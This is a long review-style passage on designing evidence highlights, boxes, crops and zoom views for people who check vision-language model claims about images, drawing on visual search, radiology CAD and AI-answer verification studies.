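In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured how often people miss targets outside a mark. Their 163 participants, nearly all recruited online, each looked at 300 displays of twelve letters on a noisy background and said whether there was a T. A third of the displays contained one.

One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter in every display with a T and in half of those without one. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group (the reliable circles) and 25% of the time for the other (the unreliable circles). Participants knew that the circles could be wrong, but not how often.

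| | No circles | Unreliable circles | Reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found, all displays | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T, with a circle on an L | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

Reliable circles helped people find more Ts overall. But when one of these circles marked the wrong letter, people found a third fewer Ts than the group with no circles. They also gave up sooner. The group without circles took 4.4 seconds to decide that a display had no T, over a second longer than people who were shown a reliable circle. Most of this difference came from a general habit of searching for less time, since the group with reliable circles took only 3.5 seconds even when no circle appeared.

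People used the unreliable circles. They found a circled T in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for people without circles. But when the circled letter was an L, they went on searching as thoroughly as if there had been no circle.

It was partly sensible for participants with reliable circles to give up early. By design, when a circle marked an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20% for them and 43% for participants with unreliable circles. When asked afterwards, participants had a rough idea of this difference. They had learned when further searching was likely to find a T, and as a result those with reliable circles missed more Ts.

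For region links, this means that better links will be wrong less often, but raters will also trust them more, so each wrong link will be more likely to cause a miss. The pointers that Sarch and colleagues tested were right 73% of the time, which is very close to the accuracy of the reliable circles. The result should carry over best to claims that require a search, such as the one about the only customer, and much less to the price on a sign, where the rater has nothing left to search for once she has found the right sign.

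Instructions can help a little. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which people told to ignore the marks made fewer misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, though some overreliance remained. Telling raters to ignore the highlights also defeats the purpose of building them.

### Boxes at once, on request or after a first look

A more practical precaution is to let people look at the image before the highlight appears. Kunar tested this with computer-aided detection (CAD), in which software marks suspicious areas on a medical image. The participants had no experience reading mammograms, so they first practised on examples until they could point out the cancers.

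Participants judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition. All were originally normal, and Kunar had added a cancer to 100 of them, a prevalence of 10%. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these 100 images and healthy tissue in 20, and the other 20 had no box. Of the 900 normal mammograms, 225 had a box at a random position. So only 60 of the 305 boxes, about one in five, marked a cancer. But just 3% of the images without a box contained a cancer, so participants also had good reason to relax when no box appeared.

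Each of the two experiments had 20 participants, who each did two sessions. In one session, the boxes were on screen from the start. In the other, participants first judged each mammogram without help, and could change their answer after seeing it again with any box added. This second viewing was optional in Experiment 1 and automatic in Experiment 2.

| | Boxes on request, compared with at once | Boxes after a first look, compared with at once |
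|---|---|---|
| All cancers | More misses (32% against 26%) | Fewer misses (21% against 29%) |
| Box on the cancer | More misses | More misses (11% against 6%) |
| Box on healthy tissue, cancer elsewhere | No significant difference | Fewer misses |
| Cancer but no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Normal mammograms | Fewer false alarms (17% against 30%) | No significant difference |

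In every condition, a box on a normal mammogram made people more likely to report a cancer. People also missed many cancers when the box was absent or in the wrong place. When the boxes appeared immediately in Experiment 2, people missed 6% of the cancers inside a box but 29% of cancers overall, so they must have missed roughly 40% to 64% of the remaining cancers. The range depends on whether the overall figure gives equal weight to each type of image or to each image. The same calculation for the delayed boxes gives 26% to 36%.

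Participants asked for the optional boxes on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer to find, which suggests they could not tell when they needed help. Interfaces that show a highlight only when the rater clicks on a claim may have the same problem. Raters are least likely to click on a claim that sounds right, such as an ordinary price for oranges, even when a box around the sign would quickly show them the mistake. A team with this kind of interface should log clicks to find out how often raters accept a claim without looking at the evidence.

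The comparison with optional boxes is also the weaker of the two. Kunar excluded one participant who answered most images in under a fifth of a second, and then excluded 14% of the remaining responses as too fast or too slow. In Experiment 2, where participants were told to take their time, Kunar excluded about 1% of responses on those grounds.

Kunar recommends this order for clinics, but the fall in misses from 29% to 21% is weaker evidence for a first look than it seems. The gain came from images where the box was in the wrong place, and participants may not have found the cancers in them. They spent 1.3 seconds on the first look and only 0.5 seconds on the second, which is too short for another search. Kunar's explanation is that the box made them think the software had spotted something they had missed, so they changed their answer to "cancer". The experiment counted this answer as a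 success, even though the box was on healthy tissue, because participants never had to show where the cancer was.

Signal detection measures partly support this explanation. Sensitivity (d′) was about the same whether the boxes appeared at once or later, while the criterion moved towards answering "cancer". That shift should also have produced more false alarms, but it did not, which Kunar finds puzzling. The equivalent in an annotation project would be a rater who marks a claim as wrong because a box looks odd, without finding the error, so that the label is correct only by luck.

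The delay also made correct boxes less useful. People missed 11% of correctly boxed cancers when the box came second and 6% when it was there from the start, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. Based on these rates and the estimates above, a first look without boxes would reduce misses overall only if the share of relevant details with a misplaced box or none exceeded a threshold of roughly 15% to 26%. Current region links may well be that inaccurate, but the calculation uses miss rates from novices who glanced at mammograms for about a second.

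There is other evidence against having people look at the image before the marks appear. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on the first pass if they knew that marks would follow. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice. Only one study varied whether clinicians saw the advice before or after making their own assessment, and they did better when they saw it first. An annotation team would therefore do best to try both orders on its own images.

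### Trained readers and wrong boxes on chest X-rays

Kunar's participants were novices, and radiologists may be less likely to be misled by a bad box. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. A single nodule or mass was visible in 120 of the images. Of these, 96 had a box on the lesion, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box only in the wrong place. Of the other 60 images, 12 had a box but no lesion. The radiologists knew that the boxes were meant to be 80% accurate.

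| Correct readings, without boxes → with boxes | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a correct box (96 images) | 70% → 83% | 82% → 99% | 64% → 85% |
| Lesion with no box (12 images) | 58% → 67% | 67% → 17% | 42% → 58% |
| No lesion, but a box (12 images) | 100% → 92% | 58% → 17% | 100% → 83% |

All three radiologists did better with correct boxes, but only Reader 2 did much worse when the boxes were wrong or missing. With boxes, Reader 2 found 97 of the 120 lesions, 95 with a correct box and 2 with no box. Reader 2 found none of the 12 lesions where the only box was somewhere else, but had found 8 of them without boxes. Reader 2 was also much faster than the others, taking a median of about 5 seconds per image when the box was correct, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the other two.

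With three readers and 12 images in each of these groups, the study can't show how common this behaviour is, but it does show that an average can hide it. An annotation team could look for annotators who behave like Reader 2 by planting a few claims with wrong boxes and checking who accepts them.

The eye-tracking results cover only the images with correct boxes. With boxes, readers first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. This suggests that they found the lesion quickly and then kept searching rather than stopping early. But every radiologist did the session with boxes first, so some of the difference may be due to hurrying through the second session. Matsumoto and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which readers with AI marks looked at less of the breast, although their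 accuracy improved.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment in which every highlight was correct. The 222 physicians received a short patient history, a chest X-ray and a suggested diagnosis, and some of the X-rays were annotated to show where the problem was. The annotations raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7%, and they then performed as well as radiologists. Radiologists gained 3.4%, which was not statistically significant, although the annotations seemed to help them a great deal too on the hardest case.

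Most caption raters are not experts in what they are looking at, so they may benefit as the non-specialists did. But Gaube and colleagues gave only correct advice. Physicians who followed every suggestion would have got every case right, so the gain could reflect either better checking or greater trust in the advice.

Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, also tested wrong advice. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI suggestions. The system explained each suggestion either by marking an area of the X-ray or by showing similar images from earlier patients. Physicians trusted suggestions with a marked area more, whether the advice was right or wrong, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = .048). Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type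 of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust without their being aware of it. Asking raters whether the boxes influence them is therefore unlikely to reveal a problem.

Explained advice can still be better than unexplained advice. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports on radiologists who judged 50 chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on diseased and healthy images) was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them. They caught 90.4% of diseased images either way, so the whole gain must have come from healthy images, where the share of correct answers would have risen from about 68% to 77%. For an annotation team, this would mean fewer false alarms but no more errors caught.

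Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, thirteen measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that performance got worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. The review defines explanations broadly, so these counts are not specific to boxes on images.

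### Two parallels from written answers

Experiments on text show most clearly how highlights affect the hit rate, because they report results separately for right and wrong answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and then the same facts where they appeared in the answer, a method they call Highlighted Chain of Thought. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

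Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 without them. They accepted 84% of the correct answers, up from 79%, but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, down from 72%. They were somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity fell from about 1.4 to 1.1) and much more inclined to accept an answer (the criterion rose from 0.1 to 0.4).

In the PageGuide experiment, highlights raised the hit rate instead, probably because PageGuide took students to evidence on a web page that they could compare with the answer. The highlights in the text study showed only that the answer used facts from the question, and an answer can use all the right numbers and still add them up wrongly. Similarly, a box that only shows which object a sentence refers to doesn't show whether the sentence is correct.

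Overall accuracy can rise despite this kind of harm. At the students' rates, highlights would raise it whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong, because the gains on correct answers would outweigh the extra missed errors. Among 1,000 answers with 65 errors, the share that Saito and colleagues found in GPT-5's sentences, accuracy would rise from about 78% to 83%, but raters would catch only 36 of the errors instead of 47.

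Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to check AI answers about science articles. One group got the full article, another got the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third got an explanation written by a language model. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
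| Correct verdicts | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Hit rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read explanations were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. By this estimate, sensitivity was almost the same in all three groups, between 1.8 and 2.0. The explanations mostly shifted the criterion, and participants who read them accepted nearly everything. These participants were just as confident as the other groups and rated their workload as low as people with passages did.

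The explanations were biased because the researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, even when it was wrong, though some of the explanations contradicted the answer. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer. Fairer explanations would probably do less harm. But software that must find a supporting region for every claim has the same bias, which led to the box around the lemons' sign.

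Retrieved passages are the closest text equivalent to a good region link, because the reader sees the relevant evidence and judges the answer herself. They saved 13 seconds per answer without a significant loss of accuracy. For answers that combined facts from different parts of the article, accuracy was lower with passages than with the full text, but not significantly. Raters could have the same difficulty checking a count or a claim about the whole scene if they saw only a few boxed regions.

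### Marking every candidate

Marking everything that could be the target avoids favouring one place. In experiments by Li and colleagues, yellow squares that did this reliably reduced misses only for the faintest Ts. Most of the misses they prevented were ones the same person would have made again on a second look at the same display, so asking raters to check their own work is unlikely to prevent these misses.

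It matters what the marks point to. In earlier online experiments by the same team, simply making people look in more places did not help, whether with a yellow dot that lit up random positions for half a second or a window that moved across the display in a spiral.

The time cost varied between the laboratory and online experiments:

| | Displays with squares | Effect of the squares on search time |
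|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Experiment 1 | Half | No significant change |
| Laboratory, Experiment 2 | A quarter | Slower for the more visible Ts, no significant change for the faintest |
| Earlier online experiment | A quarter, mostly towards the end | Slower whether or not there was a T |

Li and colleagues suggest that the squares cause less delay once people are used to them, which would explain why there was no significant delay when half of the displays had squares. Some delay is hard to avoid, though, because the squares also draw attention to faint letters that turn out to be Ls, and people need time to rule those out.

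The online participants also seem to have put in less effort. They were less sensitive than the students in the laboratory, took longer to find the Ts and gave up sooner when there was no T. They worked without supervision, on smaller screens with more closely packed letters, and had fewer breaks. Many annotation projects use online workers in similar conditions, so a team should expect some slowing unless its own measurements show otherwise.

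Marking everything is much harder in a photograph. The experimenters knew where every letter was because their software had drawn them. An object detector outlining everyone at the fruit stall might miss the customer behind the awning, who is also the person a rater is most likely to overlook. The rater could then see outlines around everyone else and assume she has seen all the customers.

### Options for claims about images

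These findings suggest several ways to design a highlight. Only the first design in this table has been part of an experiment on AI answers with visual evidence, and the students in that experiment judged whole answers about web pages rather than single claims about a picture.

| Design | At the fruit stall | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Box on click | A click on the price claim shows a box around the sign | PageGuide: more wrong answers caught |
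| Look first | The rater gives a verdict on the only customer, then sees the box | Kunar, mammograms: fewer misses overall, but more when the box was right |
| Mark every candidate | Outlines appear around all the people in the picture | Li and colleagues, letters: fewer misses of the faintest targets |
| Mark counter-evidence | One box shows the man in the cap, another shows someone who might be a second customer | Some promising results with written explanations, but not with images |

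Hiding the highlight until the rater has looked at the image makes most sense for claims that need a search, such as "the only customer" or "there is no dog". To check a price on a small sign, the rater has to find the sign anyway, so the interface might as well highlight it at once. If the interface hides the highlight at first, it should store the rater's verdicts from before and after the highlight appears. The team can then compare how often the highlight turned a right verdict into a wrong one with how often it helped correct an error.

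Kunar's participants needed only half a second to give a second verdict, but even that would add one to two hours of work for each HalDec-Bench annotator. Someone who has to reread a claim would need longer, which is another reason to use the delay only where it is likely to help.

Marking every candidate works best for checking counts and claims that something is the only one of its kind. The interface could also ask the rater to outline any object the software missed, which gives her a reason to search the unmarked part of the picture.

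Showing counter-evidence could help with the lemons' sign. The software would prompt a second model to assume that the claim is false and mark any evidence against it, which should lead it to the £3 sign on the oranges. The boxes for and against the claim should look alike, because green for support and red for doubt would suggest a verdict. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work on written claims in which explanations for and against a claim reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

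Most claims by a strong model are correct, so most boxes for counter-evidence would mark nothing important. Raters might soon learn to ignore the boxes, or might start to doubt correct claims. The experiment by Moher and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. When the circles were usually wrong, people still checked the circled letter, then searched the rest of the display, and did not raise significantly more false alarms than people who had no circles.

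## Magnification, crops and loss of context

An accurate box around a price sign doesn't help a rater who can't read the price. She has to enlarge that part of the image, either with a zoom control or in a crop, which is a part of the image cut out and shown alone, and she then loses sight of some or all of the rest. No published experiment seems to have compared zoom controls or crops for people who check the outputs of vision-language models, so most of the evidence comes from studies of object naming, letter search, simulated factory inspection and map reading.

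### What zooming changes

How big a detail looks depends on its visual angle, the angle it takes up in the viewer's field of vision:

θ = 2·arctan(size / (2·distance))

Suppose the photograph of the fruit stall is 4,000 pixels wide, and the 3 on the price sign is 40 pixels high. The interface fits the photograph into a panel 1,000 pixels wide, which shrinks the 3 to 10 pixels. On a screen with four pixels to the millimetre, viewed from 50 cm away, one degree of visual angle covers about 35 pixels, so the 3 takes up about 0.29°. Zooming in fourfold brings the 3 back to 40 pixels, or about 1.1°, but the panel then shows only a quarter of the photograph's width and height, or a sixteenth of its area.

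Leaning closer also increases the visual angle. At 25 cm the 3 would look twice as big, and the whole photograph would still be on the screen. However, the software shrank the photograph by merging each block of 16 pixels into one, and leaning in doesn't restore the lost detail. Zooming does, until each pixel in the file has its own pixel on the screen, which in this example happens at fourfold zoom. Further zooming makes the 3 bigger but adds no detail. If the interface loads a reduced copy of the photograph to save time, even zooming in to fourfold will only enlarge that copy.

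Zooming doesn't help when the original file has too few pixels to show a detail clearly. *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* cites a study of reading speed in which people needed about 6.6 samples (roughly, pixels) per letter height for letters 0.25° high, and 9.5 for those 2.7° high. By that standard, a digit five pixels high in the file will be hard to read at any size, so the rater needs a "can't tell" option to avoid guessing.

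Magnification also stops speeding up reading once text reaches the critical print size. Reading speed rises quickly with text size up to that point and then levels off, according to *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision on reading*. An automatic zoom should therefore stop soon after the text becomes easy to read, because zooming further hides more of the picture for no benefit.

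A larger panel enlarges details without hiding any of the photograph. In a panel 2,000 pixels wide, the 3 would be 20 pixels high. However, many raters work on laptops too small for such a panel, and people can take in only so much of a big screen. Krupinski (2014), in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, puts the limit at a screen diagonal of about 80% of the viewing distance.

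### Small objects and their surroundings

People are bad at labelling small objects even when they take great care. In *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) describe a test in which one of them annotated 500 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of labelled everyday scenes, and they compared his boxes with COCO's own. He did better than a leading object detector of the time on medium and large objects, but on objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels his results were poor and he had no advantage over the detector.

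These results come from one person, and some of his apparent mistakes may be errors in COCO's labels, which were made by people who faced the same difficulties. Hosoya and colleagues point out that annotators overlook small objects and struggle to identify the ones they find. Zooming in helps raters identify objects if the image file has enough detail, but it can also make them overlook more objects because they see less of the image at a time.

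Surroundings help people most when they are recognizing small objects. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten experiments, each with 80 online participants. In most experiments, a box first showed where the object would be, then the image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants typed a word for the object. When they saw the object alone, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects (about 1° across) and 67% of the largest (about 8°). With the whole photograph, they were 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest.

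Cropping to an object and enlarging it should therefore hurt recognition less than these figures for small objects suggest, because people can recognise a large, sharp object with little help from its surroundings. The experiments didn't test this directly, since they compared different large and small objects and didn't enlarge any of them. People may still need context to recognise a tiny object that looks blurry when enlarged.

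The context doesn't have to be sharp. Moderately blurring everything except the object made no difference to accuracy, and neither did cutting the image into four pieces and shuffling the ones without the object, but shuffling 16 pieces reduced accuracy. When the surroundings appeared for a tenth of a second and then vanished, leaving only the object, people named small objects about as well as when they saw both together. Showing the whole image first and the crop afterwards may therefore be enough for recognising an object, but the rater might not remember the surroundings well enough to judge a position or a count.

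In *Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition* (2018), people named 51.4% of small objects with minimal context and 68.5% with the full image. The benefit grew roughly with the logarithm of the ratio between the area of the context and the area of the object. If the same holds for crops, widening the margin around the object to take this ratio from 1 to 2 helps about as much as taking it from 8 to 16, so even a modest margin is worth having. Extra raters made up for some of the missing context in that study. With minimal context, at least one of three people named the object 68.5% of the time, the same rate as one person who saw the full image.

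Context can also mislead. When Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman pasted objects into unrelated scenes, people were worse at recognizing them than when they saw the objects with no surroundings. Misleading context is a particular danger when checking model outputs, because a false claim often names something that would fit the scene. A dark shape under a table at a street market might well be a dog, and a rater who relies on the setting may make the same guess as the model. An enlarged crop could show her the handles of a bag.

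Enlarging an object but not its surroundings can make it harder to recognise, even though larger objects are normally easier. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), this happened with objects that were two to four times too big for their scene. A magnifying lens that moves over a photograph creates the same mismatch. The effect is probably weaker because raters can see the rim of the lens and know that the object is enlarged, but a lens is still a poor tool for comparing the sizes of objects.

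### The cost of seeing less at a time

Moat, Grove and colleagues (2026), in *How field of view impacts visual search strategies*, measured how a narrow view affects search when nothing is enlarged. Sixty-six people wore virtual-reality headsets and looked for one T among 24 similar shapes on a virtual wall. Some saw the display through a window that followed their head movements, and the others had no window.

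| View | Time to find the T | Fixations | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small window (8° wide) | 5.19 s | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Medium window (32° wide) | 2.85 s | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| No window | 1.67 s | 6.8 | 2.1 |

On the screen in the fruit stall example, the medium window would be about 1,100 pixels wide, slightly wider than the panel, and the small one about 280 pixels wide, similar to a magnifying lens. Participants with a window mostly turned their heads to uncover new parts of the display, then searched those parts with their eyes. A rater panning across a zoomed photograph similarly uses her hand to uncover new parts of the image.

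Moat and colleagues expected the small window to do less harm when the target was hard to tell from the other shapes, because people would attend to only a few shapes at a time anyway. They found no significant sign of this, though with eleven people in each group they could have missed a moderate difference. Every display seems to have contained a target, so the experiment measured how long people took but not how often they missed a target.

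Both accuracy and time are available from an experiment on magnifiers by Lee, Man and Chan (2019), in *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*. It simulated the inspection of manufactured parts, in which a worker looks for a fault on a large surface under a video magnifier. Twenty-eight engineering students searched for an X among 1,500 other letters. The letters were 0.27° high before magnification, almost the same as the 3 in the shrunken photograph. The students used three kinds of magnifier:

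- a full-screen view that showed only the enlarged image
- a round lens that moved over the unenlarged image
- a fixed panel at the top of the screen, with the unenlarged image below it

Each student used all three, at either twofold or threefold magnification. Half of the displays contained an X, but the students didn't know this. They could take as long as they liked.

| | Full screen | Lens | Fixed panel |
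|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per display | 272 s | 346 s | 361 s |
| Xs found | 69.6% | 49.1% | 52.7% |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 54.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |

The full-screen view was faster and more accurate, and students rated it less tiring on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The lens and the panel did not differ significantly in time or workload. No student reported an X that wasn't there, so the higher hit rate can't have come from a greater willingness to say "yes".

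Context could still be useful despite this result. The full screen displayed five times as much enlarged image as either the lens or the panel. At twofold magnification, covering the whole image took at least 64 full screens but about 320 positions of the lens. The surroundings in the lens and panel views were also blurred and showed only a small part of the whole image, so they did not provide an overview. And since the letters were in random positions, the surroundings gave no hint of where the X might be. A photograph is different in all these respects. But for photographs too, a small magnifier is a bad choice when someone has to search a large area.

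The students also seem to have searched differently with the two views. With the full-screen view, the share of Xs found grew steadily with time, which is typical of people who work through an image in order. With the panel, it grew quickly at first and then slowed, which is typical of people who search at random and recheck the same places. Lee and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the difference in performance.

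Students found 64.9% of the Xs at twofold magnification but only 49.4% at threefold, with no significant difference in the time they took. The letters were clear enough at both levels, so the extra enlargement only gave students a larger area to search. The two magnifications were tested on separate groups of 14 students, so differences in ability could explain part of the gap. Still, students who stopped sooner tended to miss more, and those using threefold magnification may have stopped before they had searched the whole image.

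The experiment also tested landmarks, which were grey arrows and a cross placed on the image to show location. Students saw none, one, five or nine of them. They found 53.6% of the Xs with no landmarks and 63.1% with nine, but neither this difference nor the differences in time were statistically significant. Lee and colleagues think the landmarks failed because the students had to search the whole image, so knowing that they were in the top left corner didn't tell them where to go next. The researchers expect landmarks to help people who need to search particular parts of an image, or who search complex scenes without a system.

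Another explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 84 displays at each level of cues contained an X, too few to reliably detect a gain of ten percentage points. A photograph also has its own landmarks, such as the awning and the table, so the rater is more likely to need a record of where she has been. The interface could provide this by shading the areas she has already viewed at high zoom.

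### Showing the image in slices

Software can also control the search by showing each part of the image in turn, so people don't have to decide where to look or when to stop. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search*, tested this in five experiments with students. The researchers cut each image into equal slices and showed them one after another in the centre of the screen for 150 milliseconds each. In the comparison condition, students saw the whole image for the same total time. The slices weren't enlarged, so any benefit came from the order of presentation.

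In the first experiment, students looked for a ring with a gap on the left among 23 rings with gaps elsewhere, then reported its colour. They had 3.6 seconds, and were right 69.6% of the time with slices and 63.0% with the whole image. A target was always present, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

In the other four experiments, students had 2.4 seconds to find one character in a crowded "Where's Waldo" scene. He was present half the time. A hit here means finding him, and a false alarm means reporting him when he is absent.

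| Hits / false alarms | Experiment 2 | Experiment 4 | Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 49.6% / 10.5% | 68.0% / 6.5% | 51.8% / 8.8% |
| Slices in the centre of the screen | 65.2% / 16.5% | 78.0% / 13.3% | 70.0% / 14.3% |
| Slices in their original positions | – | 50.7% / 18.3% | 48.1% / 24.7% |
| Same, with time to move the eyes | – | – | 69.7% / 20.5% |

In Experiment 2, slices raised sensitivity (d′) from 1.05 to 1.40. They also made students readier to report the character: the criterion, calculated from the group averages, fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.3. Sensitivity was also higher with slices in Experiment 5 (1.68, against 1.24 with the whole image), but it hardly changed in Experiment 4 because the extra hits came with so many extra false alarms.

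Diaz and colleagues first suspected that slices helped by removing the clutter around the part being searched. In Experiment 3 they put a second crowded scene behind the slices, which made no significant difference. However, a thick red frame around each slice may have made the background easy to ignore.

The last two experiments pointed to eye movements. When the slices appeared in their original positions, students had to move their eyes to follow them, and their performance fell sharply. It recovered when a cross marked the next position for a quarter of a second before each slice, but the pauses lengthened each trial from 2.4 to about 8.8 seconds. People take in almost nothing while their eyes are moving, and Diaz and colleagues estimate that eye movements take up 15% to 25% of viewing time in an ordinary search. With slices in the centre of the screen, people don't lose that time, don't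 go back over areas they have checked and can't stop early.

The advantage may disappear without the time limit. In a pilot with no time limit, 12 people searching whole images took 4.2 seconds on average and found 88% of the targets. For many annotation teams, allowing an extra second or two would be simpler than cutting up images. The experiments used a target prevalence of 50% and blocks of four to five minutes, so they didn't test rare targets or tired raters.

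Whether slices would help raters catch errors depends on the claim. If a model writes that no customer is carrying an umbrella, a rater can catch the error by finding one, which slices should make more likely. If it writes that a dog lies under the table and there is no dog, the rater must correctly conclude that the dog is absent. Students who saw slices were more likely to report characters that were not there, so raters who see slices might accept more invented objects. Slices can also split objects and separate them from each other. Overlapping slices would prevent a boundary from cutting an umbrella in half, but no arrangement of slices lets a rater compare the position of the lemons with that of oranges several slices away.

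### Claims that suit a crop

Crops are safest when all the evidence for a claim is in one small area, as it is for text and for many colours and patterns. They are risky when the claim depends on how many things there are or where they are.

| Claim | Effect of a tight crop | A better view |
|---|---|---|
| The oranges cost £2 a bowl | Makes the price readable but may cut off the fruit it refers to | The sign and the crate it belongs to |
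| The woman's apron is green | Shows the cloth clearly | The apron with some of the scene, to judge the light |
| Four paper bags hang from a hook | May leave out a fifth bag | The whole cluster with a wide margin |
| The lemons lie to the left of the oranges | May hide one of the fruits | Both fruits in one frame |
| One melon is bigger than the others | Removes the other melons | All the melons at the same scale |
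| A dog lies under the table | Shows whether the dark shape is a bag | The shape enlarged, then the rest of the scene |
| The man in the cap is the only customer | Hides anyone else | The whole image, then each part enlarged |
| The street is busy | Hides most of the street | The whole image |

A crop can lead a rater to accept a false claim or reject a true one. If there are five bags and the crop shows four, the rater will accept a count of four and reject a count of five. For the lemons and oranges, two separate crops would let the rater confirm both kinds of fruit but not which is on the left. If the interface placed the crops in the wrong order, they would suggest that the positions were reversed.

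A single description needs several of these views, so the type of claim should determine what the interface shows. Software could choose the view with simple rules, for example by showing a wide view for any claim that contains a number or a word such as "left" or "only". When no rule clearly applies, the wide view is the safer default, because a rater who can't read a sign knows to zoom in, while a rater who sees four bags in a crop has no reason to suspect that there is a fifth outside it.

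### Manual zoom, automatic crops and overviews

With manual zoom, the rater chooses what to enlarge and by how much, and she sees the surroundings as she zooms in. But she has to notice that she needs to zoom, and she may be no better at this than Kunar's participants were at knowing when to ask for a box. If the blurred digit on the sign looks roughly like a 2, she may see no reason to look closer.

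An annotator may also feel that she has no time to zoom. For *DreamRealm* (2026), a project that builds training data to reduce hallucinations, 12 professional annotators judged whether images supported a model's responses. They worked at 500 samples an hour, or about seven seconds per sample. If zooming in and out took three seconds, an annotator who did it every time would get through only about 350 an hour. The annotators discarded samples they were unsure about, which is a sensible precaution but could remove many of the samples with small details that make zoom necessary.

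Raters also have to know how to zoom. Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson (2008), in *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*, informally asked six computer scientists, all experienced Microsoft Word users, about Word's zoom shortcut, and only one knew it. None knew that double-clicking zoomed in on Google Maps, and most had trouble reversing it. People are more used to such controls now, but visible buttons for zooming in and returning to the whole image are still an easy addition. The review also found that people worked best when they could zoom and pan at the same time with one hand.

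Sudden changes in scale are disorienting because people have to work out where they are after each jump. A short animation between the two views helps them form a picture of the layout, although it hasn't been shown to make them faster. Cockburn and colleagues also discuss fisheye views, which enlarge the centre of attention and compress what surrounds it. They keep everything on screen but distort directions, distances and sizes, so they are poorly suited to checking claims about position.

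With automatic cropping, the software finds the region for a claim, cuts it out and enlarges it as soon as the rater reaches the claim, so the rater doesn't have to notice a problem or operate any controls. This should be most useful for details that look readable but aren't. However, the software may choose the wrong region, and the rater may never look at anything else. Cropping is riskier than drawing a box around the same region, because a misplaced box still leaves the right evidence on the screen.

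A third option is to show the crop together with an overview, a smaller copy of the whole image on which a frame marks the crop's position. Cockburn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to find which of nine rectangles had rounded corners, a detail visible only at high zoom. People were fastest with an overview and a zoomable detail view, and slowest with zooming alone. The overview showed them all nine places they had to check, as an overview of the stall would show a rater every customer.

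Overviews are less useful when people already know where to look. In an experiment on maps by Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant, which the review also covers, people were no faster with an overview. When the map adjusted its labels to the level of zoom, the overview slowed them down, apparently because it gave no new information and switching between the two views took effort. People still preferred having the overview. For a claim about the price on the sign, the overview may similarly do little more than confirm that the sign belongs to the oranges.

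Comparing details that are far apart in an image puts a load on memory. If a model claims that the signs on the oranges and the melons are in the same handwriting, and the signs are at opposite ends of the stall, a rater with a single zoomed view has to memorise one, move to the other and perhaps go back. Plumlee and Ware (2006), in *Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces*, model such comparisons in terms of the limited capacity of visual working memory, the short-term store for what people have just seen. Each return visit takes one eye movement if both details are on screen, but a round of zooming and panning if they aren't. Consistent with this model, experiments found that zooming was faster than using several windows when people had little to remember, but slower when they had a lot. An interface for checking such claims should therefore be able to keep two enlarged regions open at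 once.

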